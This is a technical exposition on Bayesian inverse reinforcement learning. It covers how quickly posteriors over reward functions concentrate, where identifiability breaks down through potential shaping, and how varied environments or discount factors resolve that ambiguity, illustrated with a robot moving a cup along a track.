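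How many demonstrations this takes depends on the divergence. In the table, the demonstrator chooses between a detour and a direct route, and takes the detour with probability 0.90 under the true reward. The two rewards start out equally probable.

| Rival's probability for the detour | Log-odds added by a detour | Log-odds added by a direct run | Divergence (nats) | Demonstrations for average log-odds to reach 20 to 1 |
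|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +2.20 | −2.20 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 0.50 | +0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 9 |
| 0.80 | +0.12 | −0.69 | 0.037 | 82 |
| 0.88 | +0.022 | −0.18 | 0.0020 | about 1,500 |
| 0.89 | +0.011 | −0.095 | 0.0005 | about 5,700 |

When the rival reward gives a detour a probability of 0.10, two demonstrations are usually enough. There is an 81% chance that both are detours, which makes the odds 81 to 1 in favour of the correct reward. There is an 18% chance of one detour and one direct run, which leaves the odds even, and a 1% chance of two direct runs, which makes the odds 81 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward.

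When the rival predicts 0.88, one direct run cancels the evidence of eight detours, so the log-odds rise slowly on average. After 1,500 demonstrations, they average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 2.4, which leaves about a 10% chance that they favour the rival. The learner needs about 5,100 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of reaching odds of 20 to 1. These figures also assume that the choices are independent. If someone takes the detour every morning out of habit, their runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent choices, and a learner that multiplies the likelihoods as if the runs were independent will be too confident.

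The rival's meaning has no effect on any of this. Protecting a laptop and protecting a bystander are very different aims, but if they lead to detours with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, they are as hard to tell apart as two nearly identical aims. For rewards close to the true one, the divergence is about half the squared difference in weights, with each direction scaled by its Fisher information:

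KL(w\*‖w\* + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀ I(w\*) δ.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version of this for IRL: the divergence between two distributions over trajectories is within constant factors of the scaled squared error in the weights. So if a rival is half as far from the truth, ruling it out takes about four times as many demonstrations, as in the last two rows of the table.

If the learner has a short list of candidate reward functions, the probability of each wrong one falls exponentially with more demonstrations, most slowly for the one closest to the truth. If the weights are continuous, some wrong candidates are always closer, so no finite number of demonstrations can rule them all out. The most one can hope for is that the probability outside any given neighbourhood of the true weights goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate. Statisticians call such a posterior consistent.

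### A consistency theorem for rewards

Mandyam and colleagues proved the first such theorem for a Bayesian IRL algorithm. Their learner has n demonstration samples from a new task, each consisting of one state and the action the expert took there. It also has m samples from training tasks whose reward functions it knows. Instead of assuming the Boltzmann model, it estimates the likelihood from the training samples by a method known as conditional kernel density estimation:

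p̂(s, a|R) = Σⱼ K(dist[(s, a), (sⱼ, aⱼ)] / h) K′(dist[R, Rⱼ] / h′) / Σⱼ K′(dist[R, Rⱼ] / h′).

K and K′ are bell-shaped functions that fall as the distance grows, and the bandwidths h and h′ determine how quickly they fall. To estimate how probable an action is under a candidate reward R, the learner looks for training samples with rewards similar to R and checks how many contain a similar action in a similar state. It multiplies these estimates together across the n new samples, then multiplies the result by the prior. It never has to solve a planning problem for a proposed reward, which was the slowest step in the original algorithm.

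The theorem has three groups of assumptions. The candidate rewards must form a compact set, meaning a closed and bounded region of a space with finitely many dimensions. The prior must give some probability to the rewards within KL divergence ε of the true reward R\*, however small ε is. And the estimated likelihood must converge to the real one as m grows, which requires smooth densities, bandwidths that shrink at a suitable pace, and training rewards that cover the whole space of candidates. Then, as m and n both go to infinity,

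P({R : ‖p(·|R) − p(·|R\*)‖₁ < ε} | D) → 1 for every ε > 0.

The distance ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities that two rewards assign to each state and action. It compares predicted behaviour and does not depend on the reward values. Rewards that predict the same behaviour are at distance zero and form an equivalence class, and the posterior concentrates on the true reward's class. In the cup example, that class contains both the laptop and the bystander, so a posterior that gives each of them 50% forever satisfies the theorem.

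The proof first lets m go to infinity, so that the learner has the true likelihood. It then merges each equivalence class into a single hypothesis. No two merged hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so every hypothesis is identifiable and a 1965 theorem by Lorraine Schwartz applies.

Schwartz's argument extends the log-odds calculation to a continuum by comparing the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. The denominator, the total probability of the data, cannot shrink too fast, because the prior gives some weight to rewards that predict almost as well as the true one. The part of the numerator that comes from rewards outside the neighbourhood shrinks exponentially if some statistical test can distinguish those rewards from the truth with ever fewer errors, and compactness ensures that such a test exists.

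Taking m to infinity first removes an error that matters in practice. With a finite number of training samples, the estimated likelihood is slightly wrong, and the learner multiplies n of these estimates together. The error in the log-odds can then grow in proportion to n, just as the evidence does, so the training set has to grow with the amount of data from the new task.

Mandyam and colleagues also point out that their theorem gives no rate. It covers the rival that two demonstrations eliminate and the one that takes 5,700, and it would cover one that took a billion. A contraction rate is a sequence of shrinking distances from the truth within which nearly all the posterior probability still lies. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that every consistent posterior has some contraction rate, but this guarantees little about speed. Mildner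 (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite–Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, warns that without an established rate, a consistent posterior may concentrate arbitrarily slowly. Mildner proves rates under very general conditions, including for dependent observations. This matters for IRL because successive states in a trajectory depend on one another, although Mandyam and colleagues' proof treats them as independent.

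Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, prove a related theorem in which the posterior concentrates on the true parameters themselves. They study a decision-maker who solves a series of optimisation problems with the same unknown objective but different circumstances, such as different constraints. Their proof also relies on Schwartz's theorem, with the KL divergence averaged over the circumstances. They fix the length of the parameter vector at 1, since multiplying it by a positive number would not change any decision. They also have to assume that, for every wrong vector, there is a positive chance of circumstances in which it leads to a different best decision. Mandyam and colleagues avoid this assumption by showing concentration only on an equivalence class.

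Chan and colleagues checked the result on simulated linear and quadratic problems. The credible regions, which contain a stated share of the posterior probability, shrank as the number of observed decisions increased. They also contained the true vector about as often as that share implies. This is good evidence for the data-shortage view where its assumptions hold, because the posterior narrowed without becoming overconfident.

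### The width of the posterior

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives the rate that consistency leaves out. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) traces its origins to Laplace's work of 1810 on the central limit theorem, with later contributions from Bernstein and von Mises. For reward weights, the theorem's conclusion is that with many demonstrations the posterior is close to a normal distribution,

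P(w|D) ≈ N(ŵ, [n I(w\*)]⁻¹),

where ŵ is the weight vector that makes the demonstrations most likely, I(w\*) is the Fisher information in one demonstration and w\* is the true weight vector. "Close" here means that the two distributions give nearly the same probability to every set of weights. The variances are proportional to 1/n, so the width of the posterior in every direction is proportional to 1/√n. Halving the width takes four times as many demonstrations. The prior does not appear in the formula, because its effect vanishes in the limit.

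In the cup example, the strength of the demonstrator's preference for the detour is the difference in reward between the two routes. The true difference is 2, so the demonstrator takes the detour with probability 0.88, and each choice provides information of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, about the difference. The posterior for the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.31 after 100 demonstrations, 0.15 after 400, and 0.03 after about 10,000.

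The total error grows with the number of weights, k. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the demonstrator follows the model and the environment is deterministic, the expected squared error of the most likely weights, with each direction scaled by its information, is close to k/n for a large number of demonstrations n. They also prove that no method can achieve an error of smaller order. A reward with ten features therefore needs about ten times as many demonstrations as a reward with one feature to reach the same total scaled error.

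Demonstrations can contain different information. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) covers data that arrive in batches, where the information accumulated so far replaces n I(w\*). The plausible weights then form an ellipsoid. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar region for IRL. This region is narrow in directions where the learner has gathered a lot of information and wide where it has gathered little. The guarantee that the region contains the true weights holds only once the learner has enough information in every identifiable direction, so too little information in one direction can delay the guarantee for all of them.

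For the theorem to apply to reward weights, several conditions must hold:

- The list of features is fixed and finite, and does not grow with the data.
- The demonstrator really does choose according to the likelihood, for some weight vector w\* in the interior of the allowed region.
- The Fisher information is positive in every direction.
- The prior density is continuous and positive around w\*.

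The trajectory form of the Boltzmann model also has the smooth likelihood that the theorem requires, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of features. But the learner has to know β, and no two features can be perfectly correlated. Otherwise, the demonstrations provide no information about at least one direction in parameter space.

### What the theorems take for granted

These theorems need two conditions to show that a posterior settles on the true reward, and more demonstrations cannot satisfy either. The first is that the likelihood describes how the demonstrator really chooses. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's upper bounds and Mildner's rates still hold when no candidate would produce the demonstrations under the likelihood, but the learner then converges on the candidates that fit best, which may not include the true reward. The second condition is that the true reward and its rivals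 lead to different behaviour in the scenes the learner observes. Theorems such as Mandyam and colleagues' don't need this condition because they treat rewards that lead to the same behaviour as equivalent.

The requirement of a fixed list of features excludes many modern reward models, in which a neural network learns the features as well as the weights. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to predict properties of molecules, varying the amount of training data over 30 independent runs. The final layer of each network kept an approximate posterior over its weights. With more data, the predictions became more accurate and less uncertain, but the posterior over the weights widened. Its average standard deviation rose from 0.05 with 1% of the training data to 0.11 with 20%. They found the same pattern in five other molecular data sets.

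Both can happen because the variance of a prediction is roughly Σᵢ zᵢ²σᵢ², where z is the list of features that the network computes for a molecule and σᵢ is the posterior standard deviation of weight i. The network learned to rely on the features whose weights were the most certain, so the sum shrank although the average σᵢ grew. This does not contradict the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, because the features, and so the meaning of the weights, changed with every data set, and the method only approximated the posterior. A reward model with learned features has the same structure, so the width of its posterior over weights may be a poor guide to the uncertainty in its reward for any particular action.

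### Tests on grids and simulated patients

Mandyam and colleagues tested their algorithm, KD-BIRL, in three grid worlds and a medical simulator. They compared it with AVRIL, a faster method that fits an approximation to the posterior instead of sampling from it. In the smallest grid, they also compared it with Ramachandran and Amir's original algorithm. A second version of AVRIL used the training tasks to set the mean and variance of its prior.

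| Environment | Quantities to infer | Known training rewards | Result for KD-BIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 grid | 4 state rewards | 2 | Posterior concentrated near the true reward in each state |
| 5×5 grid | 25 state rewards | 3 | Mean reward leads to the right goal, but is wrong in some other states |
| 10×10 grid | 2 feature weights | 2 | Correct signs and relative sizes |
| Sepsis simulator | 3 feature weights | 4 | Regret lower than or similar to that of both versions of AVRIL with fewer than 1,000 samples |

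In the 2×2 grid, only one cell had a reward. The posterior from Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm was close to the truth but wider than KD-BIRL's. Neither version of AVRIL produced a posterior that was concentrated in every cell, and both posteriors were almost flat in one cell where the true reward was zero. In the 5×5 grid, the learner had to infer 25 numbers, and kernel methods do badly with so many. For the 10×10 grid, Mandyam and colleagues used the agent's horizontal and vertical position as features, which reduced the problem from 100 numbers to two weights. They tested two pairs of true weights with different priors. For the pair (1, 1), the prior was centred on 0.5, so it favoured positive weights before any demonstrations.

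The sepsis simulator models hospital patients whose condition responds to combinations of drugs and other treatments. Each state contains 46 measurements, such as blood pressure and heart rate. A neural network compressed these measurements and the treatment into three features. The researchers chose the true weights, trained an optimal policy for them, and used its decisions as demonstrations. For each of four sets of true weights, they measured the regret from following rewards sampled from the posterior. KD-BIRL consistently had lower regret than the standard version of AVRIL. AVRIL with the informative prior gave much more variable results, which Mandyam and colleagues attribute to the large variance of that prior.

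They interpret the lower regret as a sign that KD-BIRL's posterior concentrates faster. This is plausible, and with a fifth set of weights they plotted a posterior concentrated around the true values. But regret measures concentration only indirectly, because it ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the choice of treatment. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers measured the regret of AVRIL's learned policy instead of sampling rewards from AVRIL's posterior.

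The consistency theorem doesn't explain these results either. It requires training rewards that cover the whole space of candidates, and the experiments used only two to four. With so few, the estimated likelihood for any candidate is a weighted average of the behaviour recorded in the training tasks. If the true reward leads to behaviour that no such average can reproduce, no number of new demonstrations will correct the likelihood. The experiments suggest that related tasks can help even when the theorem's conditions are far from met, but they don't show how the posterior behaves as n becomes large.

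### Borrowing evidence from related tasks

Related tasks with known rewards can speed up concentration in two ways. They show which objectives are common, which improves the prior, and they show how people with a given objective behave, which improves the likelihood. By the log-odds calculation, a prior that favours the true reward by 20 to 1 is equivalent to about 1,500 demonstrations when the rival predicts 0.88, and to about two when the rival predicts 0.10. If the earlier tasks make the true reward look rare, so that the prior odds are 20 to 1 against it, the learner needs about 1,500 extra demonstrations to reach even odds in the 0.88 case.

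Mandyam and colleagues designed their method for fields where demonstrations are scarce but objectives are sometimes recorded. For example, a clinician treats a limited number of patients, but the notes may state the aim of each treatment. The learner could then use other clinicians' records to interpret a new clinician's decisions.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using many tasks in which the true reward is known. They make no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions. In most of their tests with a simulated robot arm, the network trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. It could then infer the goal of a new reaching task quite well from a single demonstration in which the arm moved at random 87% of the time.

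The number of training tasks mattered a lot. In one test, the demonstrating arm only circled a point that was away from the goal. The table shows how close the resulting policy came to the goal, where 1 means reaching it and 0 means getting no closer than at the start.

| Training tasks | Reaching, 100 labelled states per task | Reaching, 10,000 labelled states | Pick-and-place, 100 labelled states | Pick-and-place, 10,000 labelled states |
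|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.96 for reaching and 0.90 for pick-and-place. The method needs less data from the new task but more from the training tasks, which is worthwhile if a simulator can easily supply the labels. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough training data and a sufficiently flexible network, the predicted reward converges to the posterior mean. The prediction is still no more accurate than the demonstrations allow, and the mean alone does not show how wide the posterior is.

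This approach depends on the new demonstrator behaving like the ones in the training tasks. The network can interpret circling around the wrong point because it was trained on many arms that did the same with known goals, but its predictions would be wrong for a demonstrator with a different habit. The labelled states must also cover everywhere the new policy might go. When they did not, the network sometimes predicted rewards that were too high in some places, and the policy went there. KD-BIRL has similar requirements, and Mandyam and colleagues expect its likelihood to be less accurate if the training demonstrators are not optimal for their stated rewards.

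Data from related tasks may greatly reduce the number of demonstrations a learner needs without changing the rate at which further demonstrations narrow the posterior. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) proves a similar result for learners that estimate the values of actions in several tasks at once. As long as no task's values follow exactly from those of the others, data from other tasks may improve the constants in the contraction rate but not its order, which depends on the data from the target task. If the same holds for rewards, a learner with a thousand related tasks starts with a much narrower posterior but still needs about four times as many demonstrations of the new task each time it halves the remaining width.

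## The view that only varied conditions remove the ambiguity

Even unlimited data cannot distinguish between reward functions that predict exactly the same behaviour. This is the argument for the view that more demonstrations help only if conditions vary.

Perfectly correlated features are one source of this ambiguity. Another, which is harder to remove, is that people plan ahead. They choose an action partly for its immediate reward and partly for where it leads, and their behaviour reveals only the combined value of the two. Someone who always reaches for a certain door handle may like the handle or the room behind the door.

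### Potential shaping

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add bonus rewards so that a machine learns faster, and a badly chosen bonus can ruin the task. A robot that earns a point for each step towards a table, and loses nothing for stepping back, can collect points forever by rocking to and fro. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the discounted change in potential at every step:

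R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. This potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, it is also the only change with that guarantee, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of bonus schemes to bonuses that lacked this form.

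Adding up the bonuses along a trajectory shows why shaping is safe:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every term except the first potential cancels, so all courses of action from the same starting state lose the same amount and keep their ranking. A designer can therefore add shaping without changing which behaviour is best, but a learner can't infer the potential from behaviour. The demonstrator's mistakes don't help either, because in the Boltzmann model the chance of a mistake depends only on differences in value between actions, and shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s). Mistakes do reveal the scale of the reward if the learner knows β, since doubling the reward makes them less frequent.

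### One reward for every value function

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described the complete set of rewards that explain a given policy. Their demonstrator has an entropy-regularised policy, which maximises the expected discounted sum of the reward plus λ times the entropy of the demonstrator's choice at each step. A larger λ makes the choices more random, so λ plays the part of 1/β. With T(s′|s, a) for the probability of moving to s′, the demonstrator's values and policy satisfy

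Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

This differs from Ramachandran and Amir's action form only in that the values account for randomness in the demonstrator's future actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, proves that both kinds of policy leave the same ambiguity.

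Suppose the learner knows the policy exactly, as well as T, γ and λ. Taking the logarithm of the last equation and substituting for Q gives

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) V(s′).

The only unknown on the right is V. Now put any function v in its place and let the formula define R. Then R(s, a) + γ Σ T v equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and the equation for the value function becomes

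λ log Σ_a exp((λ log π(a|s) + v(s))/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities of the actions sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation for the demonstrator's value function under this R. When γ is less than 1 that equation has only one solution, which makes v the true value function under R and π the policy that R produces. Every choice of v therefore yields exactly one reward that explains the policy perfectly, and there are no others. Two such rewards, built from v and v′, differ by potential shaping with Φ = v − v′, averaged over the possible next states.

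With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, or n(k − 1) in total, so n numbers remain free.

### Three positions and two commands

Suppose a robot carries a cup along a track with three positions: beside a laptop, in the middle and at the far end. The command "right" moves the cup one position away from the laptop, and "left" moves it one position closer. A command that would push the cup off the track leaves it where it is. Let γ be 0.5 and λ be 1. From unlimited demonstrations, the learner knows that the demonstrator chooses "right" with probability 0.73 beside the laptop, 0.88 in the middle and 0.73 at the far end.

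The reward consists of six numbers. The policy fixes three combinations of them, because the probability of "left" in each position follows from that of "right". The three values of v, one per position, can be chosen freely, so infinitely many rewards fit the policy. The table shows three of them.

| Position and command | Probability | Keep away: v = (2.63, 4.63, 6.63) | Push right: v = (0, 0, 0) | Paid to leave: v = (6, 0, 0) |
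|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the laptop, right | 0.73 | 0 | −0.31 | 5.69 |
| Beside the laptop, left | 0.27 | 0 | −1.31 | 1.69 |
| Middle, right | 0.88 | 1.19 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Middle, left | 0.12 | 1.19 | −2.13 | −5.13 |
| Far end, right | 0.73 | 3.00 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Far end, left | 0.27 | 3.00 | −1.31 | −1.31 |

"Keep away" rewards only the cup's position, giving more reward the farther the cup is from the laptop. "Push right" rewards the command itself, wherever the cup ends up. "Paid to leave" gives a large bonus for moving away from the laptop and a penalty almost as large for moving back. All three predict the same probabilities, so no record of this demonstrator on this track can distinguish between them.

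One of the three free numbers is trivial, because raising v by c in every position adds the same amount, (1 − γ)c, to every reward and so changes no decision in any environment of this kind. The other two affect what the demonstrator appears to want.

### The posterior after unlimited data

We can describe any reward on the track by a policy π and a value function v, and the likelihood depends only on π. Bayes' rule then splits the posterior into two factors:

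P(π, v|D) = P(π|D) P(v|π).

The last factor is the prior for v given the policy, and it does not depend on the demonstrations D. As demonstrations accumulate, P(π|D) concentrates on the true policy, and the posterior approaches the prior restricted to the rewards that predict this policy. These rewards form an equivalence class like the one on which KD-BIRL's posterior concentrates. Within the class, the odds between any two rewards stay the same as in the prior, so if "keep away" started out ten times as probable as "push right", it stays ten times as probable.

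Suppose instead that the six reward numbers have independent normal priors with variance 1. After unlimited demonstrations, the variance is zero in three directions of the six-dimensional space and still 1 in the other three. The variances of the individual rewards settle at 0.69 for leaving either end of the track, 0.55 for both commands in the middle, and 0.26 for pushing against either end. All six variances fall at first, so someone monitoring them might expect them to keep falling. With a flat prior over unbounded rewards, the posterior has infinite total mass, so it never becomes a probability distribution.

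Econometricians have studied this situation as inference in partially identified models. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) showed that data can still shift beliefs about a quantity missing from the likelihood if the prior links it to one that is present. On the track, a learner that expects people to care about positions more than commands will draw strong conclusions about v from the policy. Data prompted those conclusions, but their content comes from the link assumed in the prior, which more data cannot check.

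*Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) compares Bayesian credible regions with frequentist confidence regions. A confidence region must contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, whatever the true value is. In large samples, the credible region typically lies inside the set of values that fit the data, whereas the confidence region extends slightly beyond that set. A learner's 95% credible region can therefore exclude rewards that fit the demonstrations perfectly. If the true reward is one of these, more demonstrations of the same kind will not return it to the region. Chan and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming sufficiently varied circumstances.

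### A second environment

The same algebra points to a remedy. Suppose someone with the same reward also acts in an environment with transition probabilities T̃ and discount factor γ̃, where their policy is π̃ and their value function is ṽ. The two expressions for R(s, a) must agree:

λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T v = λ log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃ ṽ.

There is one linear equation for each state and action, which gives nk equations in 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough that these equations leave only a constant shift undetermined. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test that a computer can run. The test places the matrices I − γT_a and I − γ̃T̃_a side by side for each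 action a, then stacks the results for all the actions. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1.

Suppose someone mounts the robot on the track the other way round, so that each command moves the cup in the opposite direction. The stacked matrix for the two mountings is six by six and has rank 5, as the test requires. If the demonstrator adjusts fully to the change, demonstrations with both mountings identify the reward up to a constant.

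Two demonstrators with different patience can also remove the ambiguity, even in the same environment. A demonstrator with γ = 0 considers only immediate rewards. Under "keep away", this person would choose each command half the time, because the immediate reward depends only on where the cup already is. Under "push right", the probabilities would stay at 0.73, 0.88 and 0.73. If "keep away" is true, about 25 choices beside the laptop bring the average log-odds to the equivalent of 20 to 1 in its favour.

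Discount factors of 0.50 and 0.51 also pass the rank test, but they hardly help. Under "keep away", the probability of "right" beside the laptop would rise only from 0.731 to 0.737, and it would take about 30,000 choices in that position to reach the same odds. The rank test gives only a pass or a fail, so Cao and colleagues recommend looking at the singular values of the system, which measure how strongly errors in the estimated policies affect the answer. Rolland and colleagues prove a related result for cases where the learner has only estimated the transition probabilities. If the estimates are within ε of the truth, the learner can trust the test when the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is above ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor.

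In a numerical test, Cao and colleagues generated a random environment with ten states and five actions and computed the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95. They then fitted a reward to this policy from six random starting points. Each fitted reward reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but none matched the true reward. Sampling error did not cause these failures, because the policy was exact. When they added the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.25, all six fits recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

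Random differences between environments are often enough. Rolland and colleagues generated environments with 18 states and five actions from 100 random seeds, and the rank was 35, the highest possible value, every time. In a grid of 100 cells, the test also succeeded for two environments that differed only in how often a move went astray, 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other. Such variation is easy to create in simulation, but it may be hard to find two human demonstrators who want the same thing and have different discount factors that the learner knows.

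A deadline can supply variation within a single environment. If a task ends after a fixed number of moves, a planner who knows this behaves differently near the end, when there is less future to consider. Cao and colleagues prove that this change in behaviour can identify a reward that stays the same over time, as long as the learner knows the value of the final state. On the track, three moves are enough to meet their conditions for deterministic environments if the cup starts beside the laptop, where "left" keeps it in place. The learner needs many demonstrations of every stage of the task, because it has to learn a separate policy for each number of moves remaining.

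### When the learner chooses the conditions

Some learners can choose the environments in which they observe the demonstrator. Amin and Singh studied such a learner in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They call an ambiguity representational if it survives in every environment, and experimental if some other environment would remove it. They assume that the demonstrator never errs and that the reward depends only on the state. Under these assumptions, the only representational ambiguity is in the reward's units and zero point, neither of which changes the optimal behavior.

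One of their examples is an agent that always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y, which lies on some of those paths, is slightly rewarding too. When the walls are rearranged, the agent's path shows that it also values y. In another maze, it prefers y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows how the two rewards compare.

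If the learner can set the transition probabilities freely, Amin and Singh's algorithm recovers the reward in two stages. First, it has the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and continues with the winners until it finds the best state. It finds the worst state in a similar way. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a lottery between the best and worst states. The learner adjusts the odds of the lottery to find the point at which the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. Each new environment halves the uncertainty about all these states at once, so about 21 environments are enough for 100 states and a precision of 0.01. However, the learner has to observe the complete policy in each environment, and few real experimenters can set transition probabilities freely.

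Amin and Singh therefore also tested a learner that could only add or remove walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in any square was above 5, even in the best result from 100 random mazes and several settings of the algorithm. After 25 mazes chosen at random, the largest error averaged 0.97. When the learner chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, it fell to 0.27. More random mazes also seemed to stop helping after a while, perhaps because they were too similar to earlier ones, just as demonstrations can have too little variation in their features.

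Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person who brings the same underlying concerns, such as safety and courtesy, to a series of tasks, each with its own known goals. If the learner can choose the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the precision, and does not depend on the number of states. The learner adds a known task reward to every state and observes whether the person stays there or leaves for a reference state. This shows whether the state's unknown reward is above or below a threshold, so the learner can run a binary search for all states in parallel.

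Most learners cannot choose their tasks. If the same task keeps recurring, the learner cannot identify the reward, but it can copy a single demonstration. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes, meaning tasks in which the learner's policy loses more than ε and the person has to demonstrate a better one. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of plausible reward weights and acts on the weights at its centre. Each mistake cuts the ellipsoid through the centre, and the algorithm encloses the remaining part in a smaller ellipsoid. With d weights, it makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is about 1,570 for ten weights and ε = 0.01. For any algorithm, some sequence of tasks causes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

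This bound holds for any sequence of tasks, even though the learner may never identify the reward. But it only limits how often mistakes happen and doesn't restrict when they happen. A learner could complete a thousand similar tasks without error and then fail in the first unfamiliar one, because the earlier tasks never distinguished between rewards that lead to different behavior in the new one. The method also relies on someone noticing the failure and being able to correct it afterwards.

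### Restricting the reward

The learner can also narrow the possibilities by assuming more about the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, the formula for R(s, a) must give the same result for every action, which rules out most value functions. On the track, "keep away" is the only state-only reward, up to a constant, that explains the policy. Cao and colleagues show that one policy identifies a state-only reward, if such a reward exists, under the same rank condition that makes two discount factors sufficient. Most policies have no state-only explanation, so the assumption is partly testable. On the track, it requires the log-odds of "right" in the middle to equal the sum of the log-odds at the two ends, which they do (2 = 1 + 1). The policy is therefore consistent with a demonstrator who cares only about position, but it doesn't rule out one who likes pushing right.

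Known features have a similar effect. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state is the firm's capital and current productivity, which gives 400 combinations, and productivity changes at random, whatever the firm does. Identifying an arbitrary reward from two such firms would need a matrix of rank 799, but the rank was only 552. They then required the reward to be a weighted sum of three features: output, existing capital after depreciation, and new investment. The enlarged matrix had rank 803, the highest possible, and they recovered the weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. They didn't need to allow for an unknown constant, because no combination of the three features is the same in every state.

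Assuming a linear reward, as the earlier sections do, already removes some of the ambiguity from potential shaping. Adding a shaping term to a weighted sum of features gives another such sum only if the term is itself a weighted sum of those features, so a short list of features excludes most potentials. This requires the learner to have the right features.

### Harmless differences and changed dynamics

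One reply is that the ambiguity doesn't matter if the rewards never lead to different behaviour, because a machine that learns the wrong one will still do what the demonstrator wanted. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by comparing the ambiguity a data source leaves with the ambiguity an application can tolerate. For example, an application that only needs an optimal policy can tolerate any difference between rewards that have the same optimal policies. They prove that, in a fixed environment, all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann or entropy-regularised demonstrator have the same optimal policies. The reply is therefore correct for a robot that will always work on the same track, and learning more about v would be a waste of effort.

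The reply fails when someone turns the robot round. Suppose the robot learned its reward from demonstrations in the original mounting and now plans with that reward. Under "keep away", it swaps the two commands and still spends about 4% of its time beside the laptop, as the demonstrator did. Under "push right", it still chooses "right" with the same probabilities as before, but that command now moves the cup towards the laptop, so the robot spends 74% of its time there. Under "paid to leave", it spends over 99% of its time there, because it can collect the bonus repeatedly by issuing "right" against the end of the track. If "keep away" is the true reward, the average reward per step falls from 2.48 to 0.38 under "push right".

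If v = 0, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability in the demonstrations. A robot that maximises this reward reproduces those probabilities in every environment, so if the demonstrated action was "push right", it keeps pushing right whatever that now leads to. The rewards that explain a policy therefore always include one that amounts to plain copying. This weakens the argument that IRL transfers better than copying, because we can't tell from demonstrations in one environment whether the learner has found a reward that transfers or one that only reproduces the demonstrated behaviour.

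These results are compatible with those of Ng and colleagues, whose shaping is safe in every environment because the bonus depends on the state the machine actually reaches, and so changes with the dynamics. "Push right" attaches the bonus to the command instead. The two bonuses were equal in the demonstrations, where the command always led to the same place, but the command's bonus stays fixed when the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues point out that in a deterministic environment, a reward that depends on states and actions can imitate every shaping term in this way. Even the original formula can fail when the discount factor changes, because the γΦ(s′) terms no longer cancel.

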